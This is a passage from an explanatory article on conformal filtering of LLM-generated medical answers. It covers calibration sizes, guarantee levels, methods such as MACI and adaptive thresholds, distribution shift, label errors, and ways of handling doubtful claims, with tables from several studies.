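(*n* + 1)(1 − α) ≤ *n*

which rearranges to

*n* ≥ (1 − α)/α

This gives the smallest calibration set for each level. The last column assumes twenty claims per answer and a physician who labels all of them.

| Guarantee level | Fewest answers | Claims to label |
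|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 80 |
| 90% | 9 | 180 |
| 95% | 19 | 380 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,980 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 19,980 |

At the minimum size, the threshold is the largest number in the set, so a single claim determines it, and that claim may be a true one mislabelled as false. Suppose the answer with 0.15 in the example also contains a true claim that scores 0.96, and the labeller wrongly marks it false. The answer's number rises to 0.96, which raises the threshold for the 90% level to 0.96 and the one for the 80% level from 0.72 to 0.91. The guarantee still holds for the labels as given, but the filter removes more true claims.

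The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a clinic collects one set and uses its threshold for months. If that set is small, it is more likely to contain unusually few high-scoring errors by chance, which would make the threshold too low for every later answer.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how far the real success rate can stray. For independent answers without ties, the rate that a given calibration set delivers follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. When (*n* + 1)α is a whole number, the curve has a mean of 1 − α and a variance of α(1 − α)/(*n* + 2). At the 95% level, this works out as follows:

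| Calibration answers | Standard deviation of the real success rate | Chance that it is below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 percentage points | 14% |
| 99 | 2.2 percentage points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 0.7 percentage points | Almost zero |

With 19 labeled answers, about one clinic in seven would therefore get a threshold that lets false claims through in more than 10% of answers, twice the promised rate. Nineteen answers are enough to compute a threshold, but a clinic that plans to rely on it should label far more.

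### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee applies to the whole filtered answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) points out that 1 − α is not the share of true claims in an answer. Suppose a filter at the 90% level produces 100 answers with ten claims each, and ten of the answers fail. If each failed answer has one false claim, 1% of all the claims are false; if each has five, 5% are. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, and a wrong date counts the same as a dangerous dose.

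Mohri and Hashimoto tested a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen fraction of the kept claims are true, such as 70% for biographies, and found that it helped only a little.

The average share of false claims is harder to control because it can rise when a stricter filter removes only true claims. The standard extension of conformal prediction to other kinds of error requires an error measure that never rises as the filter gets stricter. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement and uses the resulting method to control the share of false claims in medical answers.

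The guarantee is also an average over questions. A filter that succeeded on 98% of questions about what a drug treats and 82% of questions about doses would meet a 90% level if the two kinds were equally common. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found that a threshold calibrated on texts about inventions and landmarks together met its target overall but was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks.

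For the same reason, a patient can't read the guarantee level as the probability that the answer on the screen is free of errors. That probability can change with anything that distinguishes the answer from the average, such as its topic or the number of claims left in it. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success, and all the failures occur among answers that still contain text. If a filter meets a 90% level exactly and 40% of its answers are empty, then 10 of every 100 answers contain a false claim, and all 10 are among the 60 that aren't empty. A patient who receives any text therefore has about a 17% chance of receiving a false claim.

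Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured this effect with GPT-6 Luna. The model searched Wikipedia and then answered 60 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The researchers scored each claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages. They split the 60 answers into calibration and test halves 100 times and averaged the results:

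| Guarantee level | Answers with any claims left | Retention | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |

At the 95% level, 83% of the answers were empty and counted as successes. The non-empty answers were much more reliable than the unfiltered ones, but still less than 95% reliable. The questions were not medical, and the model labelled its own claims, so we can infer little about clinical use from the exact figures.

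### Why one confident error per answer matters so much

Step 1 records only the highest-scoring false claim in each answer, so the scores of the other false claims don't affect the threshold. In the nine-answer example, if a better scorer halved the score of every false claim except the one at 0.91, the threshold for the 90% level would stay at 0.91. If it instead lowered only that claim's score, from 0.91 to 0.30, the threshold would fall to 0.72, and the filter would keep seven claims of the metformin answer rather than three.

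An AUROC doesn't capture this, because it averages over all pairs of true and false claims. The earlier illustration had a score with an AUROC of about 0.83. Suppose every answer has eighteen true claims and two false ones, the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, and the calibration set is very large. To remove both false claims from 90% of answers, the filter has to catch each one with a probability of √0.9, or about 95%, if their scores are independent. The table shows how many true claims would survive, with the same calculation for a random score:

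| Guarantee level | False claims the filter must catch | True claims kept, AUROC 0.83 | True claims kept, random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 9.8 of 18 | 1.9 of 18 |
| 90% | 95% | 7.1 of 18 | 0.9 of 18 |
| 95% | 97% | 5.0 of 18 | 0.5 of 18 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 2.0 of 18 | 0.1 of 18 |

An AUROC of 0.83 is better than most scores in the tests on long answers, yet at the 90% level the filter would remove more than half of the true claims. Longer answers make this worse because they can contain more false claims, and the model may be confident in any of them. For an answer with four false claims, the filter would have to catch about 97% of false claims to reach the same 90% level.

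The worst case is an error that the model repeats every time, because support counting gives it the highest possible score of 1. Suppose 10 of 99 calibration answers contain such an error. For a 90% level, *k* is 90, and the 90th smallest number is 1. No claim can score above 1, so the filter would remove every claim from every future answer, however well the score worked on the other 89.

### The first results

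Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 around the start of 2024, using 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions from Natural Questions and 50 mathematics problems. They had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers, so they checked the claims themselves with Google. Their best practical score was a form of support counting with five resampled answers.

On biographies, only about a quarter of the unfiltered answers were free of false claims. The filter could raise this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On Natural Questions and the mathematics problems, about three quarters of the unfiltered answers were already free of false claims. The filter raised both shares by about 15 percentage points, removing about a quarter of the Natural Questions claims and a tenth of the mathematics steps.

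To check the guarantee, the researchers split each set in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average success rate closely matched the chosen level. The rate varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each threshold came from only 25 answers. The small test halves probably contributed too, since measuring a success rate on few answers adds randomness, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains.

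After filtering, GPT-4 rewrote the remaining claims as continuous text. When the filter removed every claim from a biography of an athlete, GPT-4 wrote that it was uncertain about the details and recommended a search engine. The guarantee assumes that this rewriting neither adds nor drops a claim. The prompts instructed GPT-4 not to add anything, but a language model may not follow that instruction, and *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that repairing filtered text this way brings back the risk of invented claims.

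## How much of a medical answer survives, and when the guarantee breaks

Filtering to meet a strict guarantee can remove most of a useful answer. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" The reply recommended the vaccine for adults aged 50 and older, in two doses two to six months apart, once in a lifetime, and advised consulting a healthcare provider. At a 90% guarantee level, the basic conformal filter removed almost all of the reply. Their own method kept almost all of it, but at a guarantee level of only 63%.

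Their method uses a better score, which keeps more claims at the same guarantee level. It also lowers the guarantee level for questions where a strict filter would remove too much of the answer.

### A better mix of scores

The improved score is a weighted sum of four simpler ones:

- how many of five resampled answers support the claim
- the probability of being correct that the model states for the claim
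- the probability the model gives to the letter "T" when it has to answer true or false
- the claim's position in the answer

The method looks for the weights that let the filter keep the most claims. It calibrates a threshold on some labelled answers, counts the claims that survive in others, adjusts the weights, and repeats this 1,000 times. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the method replaces the yes-or-no decision about each claim with a smooth curve whose slope gives the direction of the next adjustment.

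The threshold also varies between questions, because it is calculated from a formula whose inputs include the lengths of the question and answer, the average and spread of the support scores, and the question set. To fit the formula at a 90% level, the method penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the fitted threshold is high enough for about 90% of the calibration answers. Because the formula has a separate term for each question set, the guarantee holds within each set as well as overall.

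Cherian and colleagues tested this on MedLFQA, the collection of patients' questions with mostly model-written reference answers. At a 90% level, the learned mix kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for support counting alone. In a twenty-claim answer, about eight claims would remain instead of five. This is a substantial gain, but most of the answer is still removed. Learning the weights and levels required 1,421 labelled answers in addition to the calibration set.

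### What a 63% promise is worth

The second remedy starts from a target share of claims to keep, which Cherian and colleagues set at 70%. For each answer in a separate labelled set, the method finds the highest guarantee level that would keep at least that share. It then learns to predict a suitable level for new questions from the same features as before. The researchers limited the levels to between 50% and 90%, and the method issued levels from 50% to 85%. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

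A stated level that changes from question to question could easily fail to match the real success rate. In a simulation, when the researchers left the level out of the threshold formula, the real success rate had no relation to the stated one. Including the level fixed this. On MedLFQA, they grouped the answers by stated level in steps of five percentage points, and the real success rate roughly matched the stated level in each group. About 63 of 100 answers with a stated level of 63% should therefore contain no unsupported claim.

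The level is hard to act on for a single answer, because a clinician learns there is about a 37% chance of at least one unsupported claim but not which claim it might be. Levels are more useful for deciding which answers to read first. Suppose 50 answers have a level of 55% and another 50 have a level of 85%. The first group should contain about 22.5 faulty answers and the second about 7.5, so a clinician who reads only the first group should see about three quarters of the faulty answers.

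But the method chooses the level by how much text would survive, without considering how much harm an error could do. It lowers the level most where the scores are worst at separating true claims from false ones. If that happens with questions about doses, patients get the weakest protection on questions where an error could seriously harm them. Cherian and colleagues mention setting a stricter level for high-stakes questions instead, but the filter would then remove more from those answers.

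Noh and colleagues consider adaptive levels unsuitable for medicine for this reason. They compared adaptive levels with their own method on biographies, setting the retention target for adaptive levels to match their method. Retention was similar, at 26% and 28%, but 72% of the answers with adaptive levels were free of false claims, compared with 90% for their method.

### Multiplying scores down the ranking

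Their method, Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference or MACI, keeps the guarantee level fixed and changes how the filter uses the scores. It ranks the claims from highest to lowest score and multiplies the scores together down the list. It keeps claims as long as the product stays at or above a threshold. These are the products for the metformin answer, with the same invented scores as before:

| Rank | Claim | Score | Product so far |
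|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common first drug for type 2 diabetes | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Nausea and diarrhoea in the first weeks | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Reduces glucose from the liver | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 4 | Not for people with severe kidney disease | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Food eases nausea and diarrhoea | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Rarely causes low blood sugar on its own | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 7 | Heavy drinking raises the risk of lactic acidosis | 0.83 | 0.48 |
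| 8 | Can lower vitamin B12 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 9 | Up to 5 grams a day (false) | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 10 | Most people gain weight (false) | 0.34 | 0.07 |

If the scores were exact probabilities and errors were independent, each product would be the probability that all the claims down to that row are true. A 90% level would keep only the first two claims. Real scores aren't exact, so MACI uses labelled answers to set the threshold, as the basic method does. A threshold of 0.45, for example, would keep the first seven claims.

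MACI would also keep the B12 claim a little under one time in four, because it decides at random whether to keep the next claim on the list so that the success rate is no higher than needed. Cherian and colleagues' threshold also has a random element. With either method, the same answer can lose a claim on one run and keep it on the next, which a clinic might find hard to explain.

Multiplying the scores makes the filter stricter as it keeps more claims, which is useful because a single false claim breaks the guarantee. A claim with a score of 0.90 brings the product to 0.86 after one claim at 0.95, but to 0.57 after nine such claims. The basic filter treats both cases the same way. However, multiplying doesn't change the order of the claims, so MACI can't keep a true claim that ranks below a false one without keeping the false one too. A false claim at the top of the list with a score near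 1 is as damaging as it is under the basic filter.

The scores come from three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each is given the question and a claim, and outputs a probability that the claim is true. MACI takes a weighted average of these probabilities, with weights chosen to let through as few false claims as possible while keeping most of the true ones. Averaging helps because the three models often miss different false claims. Stated confidence did poorly in the earlier comparison of scores, but there the models scored their own answers. Here, other models score the text, which is closer to fact-checking than to measuring the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

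Finally, MACI sorts questions into groups and sets a separate threshold for each. The table shows the average retention on MedLFQA. "Variable threshold" is Cherian and colleagues' method at a fixed level:

| Guarantee level | Basic filter | Variable threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The basic filter, the variable threshold and MACI all came within about one percentage point of the target overall. At the 90% level, the basic filter would keep on average less than one claim of a twenty-claim answer, the variable threshold would keep six, and MACI would keep ten. At the 95% level, MACI would keep only six.

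In Noh and colleagues' tests, MACI and the variable threshold also used different scores, so MACI's lead doesn't show that multiplying scores is the better idea. The variable threshold relied on resampled answers, while MACI used three large models to check each claim. Retention rose when the researchers moved from one model to a plain average and then to the weighted average, so better scores clearly account for some of the gain.

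Results were worse on ExpertQA, a collection of questions written by experts. For its biology and medicine questions, MACI kept 47% of claims at the 80% level, 22% at 90% and 10% at 95%. The variable threshold had a success rate of about 86% at all three levels, so it missed the two higher targets. The theory rules out such a gap when calibration and test questions are exchangeable, so the cause may be how the researchers ran the method on this data.

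### Why the two papers' baselines differ

On the same collection and at the same 90% level, the weakest method in Cherian and colleagues' comparison kept 24% of claims, while the weakest in Noh and colleagues' kept 2%, mainly because the methods differ. The method that kept 24% uses plain support counting with a threshold that varies between questions, while the one that kept 2% uses a single threshold for every question, which also removed almost all of the shingles answer.

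A minority of answers containing errors made with very high confidence can push a single threshold so high that it removes nearly every claim. A variable threshold can be higher for the kinds of answers that tend to contain such errors and lower for the rest.

This doesn't explain the whole difference. Cherian and colleagues' full method kept 39% in their own test and 31% in Noh and colleagues', so the scores or other details must have differed as well. The 2% is a poor baseline for MACI, and comparing 31% with 50% is more informative, although MACI had the advantage of three extra models.

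### An average guarantee protects risky questions least

A single threshold can meet its target overall and still fail more often on difficult questions. Noh and colleagues divided MedLFQA by the risk that an answer contains false claims. The table shows the share of filtered answers without any claim labelled false:

| Risk of false claims | Basic, 80% target | Variable, 80% target | MACI, 80% target | Basic, 90% target | Variable, 90% target | MACI, 90% target |
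|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 83% | 79% | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Medium | 83% | 81% | 79% | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| High | 73% | 78% | 80% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

With a 90% target, the basic filter leaves a false claim in 12% of high-risk answers and 6% of low-risk ones. Patients with harder questions are therefore twice as likely to receive a false claim, even though the filter meets its target overall.

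MACI removes most of this difference by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it keeps fewer claims where the risk is high. At the 90% level, it kept 41% of claims in the high-risk group, compared with 50% overall.

Separate thresholds protect only groups defined in advance. The variable threshold met its 80% target on MedLFQA as a whole, but succeeded on only 76% of questions asking for information and 85% of those asking what to do. Noh and colleagues attribute this to the method's simple formula, which used features such as text length and couldn't represent these categories well. Adding a term for each category might have solved the problem. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested a version of the method that was given each question's topic. With an 80% target, it succeeded on 81% to 83% of answers in each of eight non-medical topics.

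Each additional group also needs its own labelled answers. A hospital that wants 99 calibration answers for each of ten specialties needs 990, and it still gets no separate guarantee for pregnant patients or people with kidney disease. Defining smaller groups can't solve this completely because, as Cherian and colleagues explain, an exact guarantee for each individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

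Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method uses a small neural network, rather than predefined groups, to predict how strict the filter needs to be for each question. The network's input is a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. The method divides the claim scores by the network's prediction, then calibrates one threshold for the rescaled scores on a second set of labelled answers. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, but the success rate within each topic is only approximately right.

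On answers by Gemma 3 12B with an 80% target, a single threshold had success rates from 65% for artworks to 88% for movies. The adaptive method was more consistent across topics, with success rates between 78% and 81%, even though it wasn't given the topic. But it removed between 79% and 89% of the claims, depending on the topic, about as many as the single threshold did.

Medical subjects can differ from each other in the same way. In a multiple-choice test with Llama 2 7B, a single threshold calibrated on 16 exam subjects was too strict for questions on professional medicine and too lenient for those on clinical knowledge. A clinic might well have grouped both subjects under "medicine".

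### When harder questions arrive

Even a separate threshold for each group assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. To test what happens when they don't, Noh and colleagues ranked MedLFQA answers by their consistency with resampled answers, then put more of the consistent ones in the calibration set and more of the inconsistent ones in the test set. A clinic could create a similar mismatch by calibrating on common questions from its website and then filtering replies to patients with complicated illnesses.

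With an 80% target, MACI's success rate fell to between 65% and 77%, depending on the risk group. The researchers then tried a correction, which gives more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new ones. If *x* stands for an answer's measurable features, the weight is

r(*x*) = p_new(*x*) / p_cal(*x*)

where p_new and p_cal are how common such answers are among the new questions and in the calibration set. For example, if long questions make up 30% of new messages but only 10% of the calibration set, each long one gets a weight of 3 and each short one a weight of 70/90, or 0.78. In practice, the method trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, using text lengths and consistency scores, and estimates the weights from its output. It then resamples the calibration set with these weights and runs MACI as usual. This requires examples of the new questions but no new labels.

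These are the success rates, with retention in brackets:

| Risk of false claims | 80% target, uncorrected | 80% target, corrected | 90% target, uncorrected | 90% target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% (83%) | 76% (72%) | 85% (57%) | 93% (35%) |
| Medium | 65% (77%) | 84% (56%) | 82% (55%) | 94% (27%) |
| High | 77% (62%) | 75% (67%) | 88% (39%) | 89% (38%) |

The correction helps in most cases, but two groups remain below the 80% target, and the high-risk group does slightly worse than before. Retention fell by half for the medium-risk group at the 90% level, so Noh and colleagues' description of retention as comparable is hard to accept there.

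Reweighting can only correct for differences that show up in the chosen features. If a guideline changes, a question and its answer may look the same as they did last year, even though a claim that was true then is now false. Reweighting old answers can't fix this because their labels are out of date. It also can't help with a kind of question that the calibration set doesn't contain.

### Retrieval, empty answers and planted errors

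An average retention of 50% could mean that every answer keeps half of its claims, or that half of the answers stay whole and the rest disappear. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that help distinguish these cases. The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. *Sufficient correctness* is the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. If a patient asks for the maximum dose of metformin and the filter leaves only "metformin is a common first drug", the answer is non-empty and true but not sufficient.

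A March 2026 study examined systems that give the model a reference text to work from. It used biographies, mathematics problems and Google searches, not medical questions. The researchers always supplied a reference containing the necessary information, so search failures could not affect the results. Even under these favourable conditions, strict guarantee levels left many answers empty and kept few of the true claims.

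Larger scoring models did not reliably help. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers about as well as the 32-billion version. On biographies, a small entailment model that checked claims against the reference did at least as well as the language models' stated confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Giving a language model the reference while it scored claims also helped the filter keep more true claims.

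The researchers then broke the exchangeability assumption in two ways. First, they calibrated the filter on 50 older answers from GPT-4 and used it on answers from Qwen3-4B. The success rate fell below the target in several cases, particularly at high guarantee levels and on mathematics. With some entailment scores, the filter still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and it didn't do so consistently with other models. A clinic could face the same problem if its provider updates the chatbot's model, because the old threshold may no longer be valid.

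Second, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which they call *distractors*. GPT-5-nano wrote the distractors, and the researchers kept one only if a model judged that it might have produced that claim itself. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of replaced claims rose.

Part of this drop occurs simply because an answer with more errors is more likely to contain one that the filter misses. The researchers also selected distractors that were convincing, which made them unusually hard to catch, so the test probably overstates how quickly an ordinary filter would fail.

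Adding distractors to the calibration answers restored the success rate when their share was at least as high as in the test answers. With 25% distractors in the test set and only 10% in the calibration set, the rate stayed far below the target. With 25% in both sets, the filter left many more answers empty than it did without distractors. Someone calibrating a filter can therefore allow for more errors than have appeared so far, but they have to guess how many to expect, and the filter will remove more of every answer.

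The guarantee can also depend on retrieval. Noh and colleagues describe Conformal-RAG, a 2025 method that uses retrieved text in both calibration and filtering. It keeps more claims and gives a guarantee for each group, but they argue that it shifts the guarantee from the language model to the search system. Replacing the search system or adding new guidelines to its collection could then invalidate the threshold, much as a new language model would.

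### When the labels are wrong

All of these guarantees concern labels, and a claim labelled true may still be false. Suppose a physician could check a filtered answer perfectly. The answer would contain a false claim only if at least one of two things had happened:

- The filter kept a claim that the labelling procedure would call false. The guarantee limits the probability of this to α.
- The filter kept a false claim that the labelling procedure would call true. Let ε be the probability of this.

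The probability that at least one of two events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(the filtered answer contains a false claim) ≤ α + ε

At a 90% level, α is 0.10, so if ε is 0.05, up to 15% of filtered answers could contain a false claim. The real rate reaches 15% if the two kinds of failure never happen in the same answer and every kept claim labelled false really is false.

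ε applies to whole answers, so a small error rate per claim can add up. If 1% of kept claims are false but labelled true, and an answer keeps ten claims, ε is about 10% when the errors are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). The real failure rate at a 90% level could then be almost 20%.

The opposite mistake, labelling a true claim false, makes the filter stricter than necessary. The filter then keeps fewer claims, but the real failure rate can fall below α. In Rubashevskii and colleagues' check of 40 claims, most disagreements between GPT-4o and human judges were of this kind. MedLFQA probably has many such labels too, so its low retention may come partly from brief reference answers rather than weak scores.

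Dangerous mistakes are harder to rule out. If the chatbot and the reference answer share an error, the filter will probably keep it, because models that learned from similar texts are likely to score it highly. Cherian and colleagues' method and MACI also choose their weights using labels based on the reference answers, so they learn to keep whatever the labelling procedure marks as correct.

A stricter guarantee level does little about such errors. If ε stays at 0.05, raising the level from 90% to 95% lowers the limit on the real failure rate from 15% to 10%, rather than 5%. On MedLFQA, the same change reduced MACI's retention from 50% to 30%.

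Physicians can measure the real failure rate by checking a random sample of filtered answers without looking at the reference answers. If they find no false claims in 100 answers, the rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. If 15 of the 100 are faulty when the guarantee allows 10, the excess could still be chance, but 150 faulty answers in 1,000 would be strong evidence that the labels are wrong, the questions have changed, or the calibration set was too lenient by chance.

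## Choosing what to do with an uncertain claim

A threshold determines which claims are too doubtful to leave as they are, but not what to do with them. Conformal filters usually remove them. A system could also make a doubtful claim less specific, hedge it, mark it in place, or send it to a clinician. Each action has different drawbacks for the reader, which depend on whether the claim was wrong.

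### One prescription, five actions

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries. In one example, the summary of a conversation between a doctor and a man with heart failure contains the line "Add Carvedilol 25mg twice daily to help with blood pressure control." Carvedilol treats both high blood pressure and heart failure, and the doctor did prescribe that dose. The system still gave the line a support score of 0.50 out of 1 and flagged it.

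The doubt is probably about the reason for the drug rather than the dose. Two other lines in the summary give the same drug and dose without a reason, and both scored 1.00. In the conversation, the doctor prescribed carvedilol while discussing the man's heart failure and did not say it was for his blood pressure. A system that split the line into two claims could keep the dose and treat only the reason as doubtful.

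Suppose instead that the dose is the doubtful part, and that no other line mentions the drug. The five actions then compare as follows:

| Action | What the reader gets | Cost if 25 mg is right | Cost if 25 mg is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Nothing about carvedilol | The reader may not learn about a new drug | The error is gone, but so is the drug |
| Restate | "The doctor prescribed carvedilol." | The reader has to find the dose elsewhere | The reader has to find the dose elsewhere |
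| Hedge | "The dose may be 25 mg twice a day." | The reader may doubt a correct prescription | The wrong dose is still there to follow |
| Mark | The original line with a warning to check it | Time spent on an unnecessary check | The error remains unless the reader checks |
| Send to a clinician | Nothing until a clinician approves or corrects the line | Delay and a clinician's time | Delay, and the clinician may miss the error |

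Restating an uncertain claim seems best for a relative who only wants to know what the doctor prescribed, but it is little use to a nurse about to give the tablets.

A clinician may also notice a problem that the score can't detect. In US labelling, the starting dose of carvedilol for heart failure is 3.125 mg twice a day, raised gradually, so 25 mg looks high for a first prescription. The system only checks whether the summary agrees with the conversation, and here it does.

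### Restating a claim less specifically

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, call restating *Selective Abstraction*. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. Given the full list, the model states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of less and less specific versions and states its confidence in each.
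4. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version qualifies.
5. The model joins the selected versions into continuous text.

For the false claim about metformin's maximum dose, the series might look like this, with invented confidences:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The dose can go up to 5 grams a day. | 61 |
| The maximum dose is more than 1 gram a day. | 88 |
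| Metformin has a maximum daily dose. | 98 |

At a threshold of 85, the system would choose the second version. That version is true, but the patient wouldn't learn from it that 5 grams is too much.

To compare restating with removal, the researchers needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They used

I = 1 − ln(*m*) / ln(*M*)

where *M* is the number of things of the relevant kind and *m* is the number that fit the claim. The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while removing the claim keeps none.

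They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other topics, neither set designed for medicine. For each method, they varied the threshold and plotted the share of unsupported claims against the information kept. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. In a separate test, three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol compared 100 restated answers with the originals and chose the more useful one by majority, without knowing which was which:

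| Model | Area reduced, biographies | Area reduced, other topics | Restated answer more useful | Tie | Original more useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 11% | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 20% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 14% | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14% | 11% | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 10% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Restating doubtful claims beat removing them in all ten cases, by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on other topics. Much of this gain may come from rewriting itself rather than from the series of versions, because the full procedure was only 7% to 8% better on average than having the model rewrite each doubtful claim once.

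GPT-5.2 had the largest reduction on biographies, but it was the only model whose original answers usually beat the restated ones in the usefulness test. Goren and colleagues suggest that restating its answers often removed detail without making them much more accurate. The weaker models were much less accurate to begin with. In a sample of ten biographies, 81% of gpt-oss-120b's claims were unsupported, and restating at a threshold of 80 lowered this to 64% while keeping 76% of the information. A vague biography may well be more useful than one that is mostly wrong, but current models are closer to GPT-5.2, so its result is probably the better guide to medical use.

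High thresholds can also produce sentences with almost no content. One prompt described a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. The original answer suggested the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, or busy. At a threshold of 75, this became "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

The final rewriting step is fairly reliable. In 500 answers with about 24,400 selected claims, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the models had kept 96% of the claims intact, omitted 524 and distorted 46. That is roughly one distorted claim per eleven answers, which could matter if the claim is a dose.

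Medicine also needs a different measure of information, because a measure based on Wikidata counts scores rare details as more informative than common ones, regardless of their importance to a patient. The researchers note that medical text requires its own definitions of risk and information.

A claim can also be restated using the model's own alternative answers. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) sample many answers to a question and group them by meaning. They start from the most common answer, add the groups closest to it, and have a model write a claim that covers the whole set. If a model's replies about metformin's maximum dose were 2, 2.55 and 3 grams, the result might be "between 2 and 3 grams a day". A patient could see from this that 5 grams is too much. But if the model answers "5 grams" every time, there are no other answers with which to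 widen the claim.

Less detail doesn't always make a claim safer. Removing "mild" from "Metformin is suitable for many people with mild kidney disease" extends the claim to people with severe disease, who should not take the drug. A restated claim is safer only if the original implies it. For example, "The doctor prescribed 25 mg of carvedilol twice a day" implies "The doctor prescribed carvedilol".

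### Hedging

A hedge keeps the whole claim and adds an expression of doubt. Its effect depends on how readers react. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, including these:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
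| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the difference between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is far too large to be. People almost completely ignored answers that began with "I'm not sure", so a strong hedge may help the reader little more than removing the claim.

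In the earlier illustration, a score flagged 250 of 1,000 claims, 180 of them true and 70 false. Suppose readers reacted to hedged medical claims as they did to these phrases. If every flagged claim began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they would rely on about 7 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones. With "I'm pretty sure it's", they would rely on about 94 true claims and 36 false ones. Neither phrase helps readers tell true claims from false ones, because both get the same phrase.

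Hedges are also ambiguous in medicine because doctors use the same words to describe how often something happens. "Metformin may cause nausea" is true because some people who take metformin get nausea. If a system also uses "may" to mark a claim as uncertain, a patient can't tell whether the side effect is in doubt or just doesn't affect everyone. A better hedge might specify the doubtful detail and where to check it, such as "confirm the maximum dose on the leaflet".

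A hedge can also make errors harder to count. A lenient labeller might accept "the dose may be 5 grams a day" even if 5 grams is wrong, and a system could then meet its target by hedging everything. Jiang and colleagues prefer a less specific claim to a hedge partly because anyone can check "between 2 and 3 grams" as a plain statement.

### Marking doubtful sentences in place

Marking an uncertain claim leaves the text intact and shows a reviewer where to look. In Bedi and colleagues' system, GPT-5-mini compares each sentence of a summary with the source five times. Each comparison gives a verdict of "supported" (1), "partial" (0.5) or "unsupported" (0), and the sentence's score is the average. The system flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on labelled summaries so that at most 15% of summaries should contain an unflagged unsupported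 sentence.

They compared flagging with rejecting whole summaries at the same 15% target, using two rules for rejection. One rule used the lowest sentence score in the summary and the other used the average. The column for correct flags below is a rough estimate from the published rates:

| Source of the summary | Sentences flagged | Unsupported sentences caught | Flags that are right | Summaries rejected instead |
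|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 14% | 88% | 28% | 59–84% |
| Hospital records | 14% | 86% | 39% | 57–79% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 24% | 83% | 22% | 29–68% |
| Discharge records | 23% | 95% | 36% | 79–81% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 86% | 49% | About 28% |

Flagging preserves more text than rejecting whole summaries. A clinician who receives a flagged summary of a conversation checks about one sentence in seven, while either rejection rule would discard more than half of the summaries, including many with no unsupported sentences. However, a flagged error stays in the text until someone corrects it, whereas rejecting a summary keeps its errors from reaching the reader.

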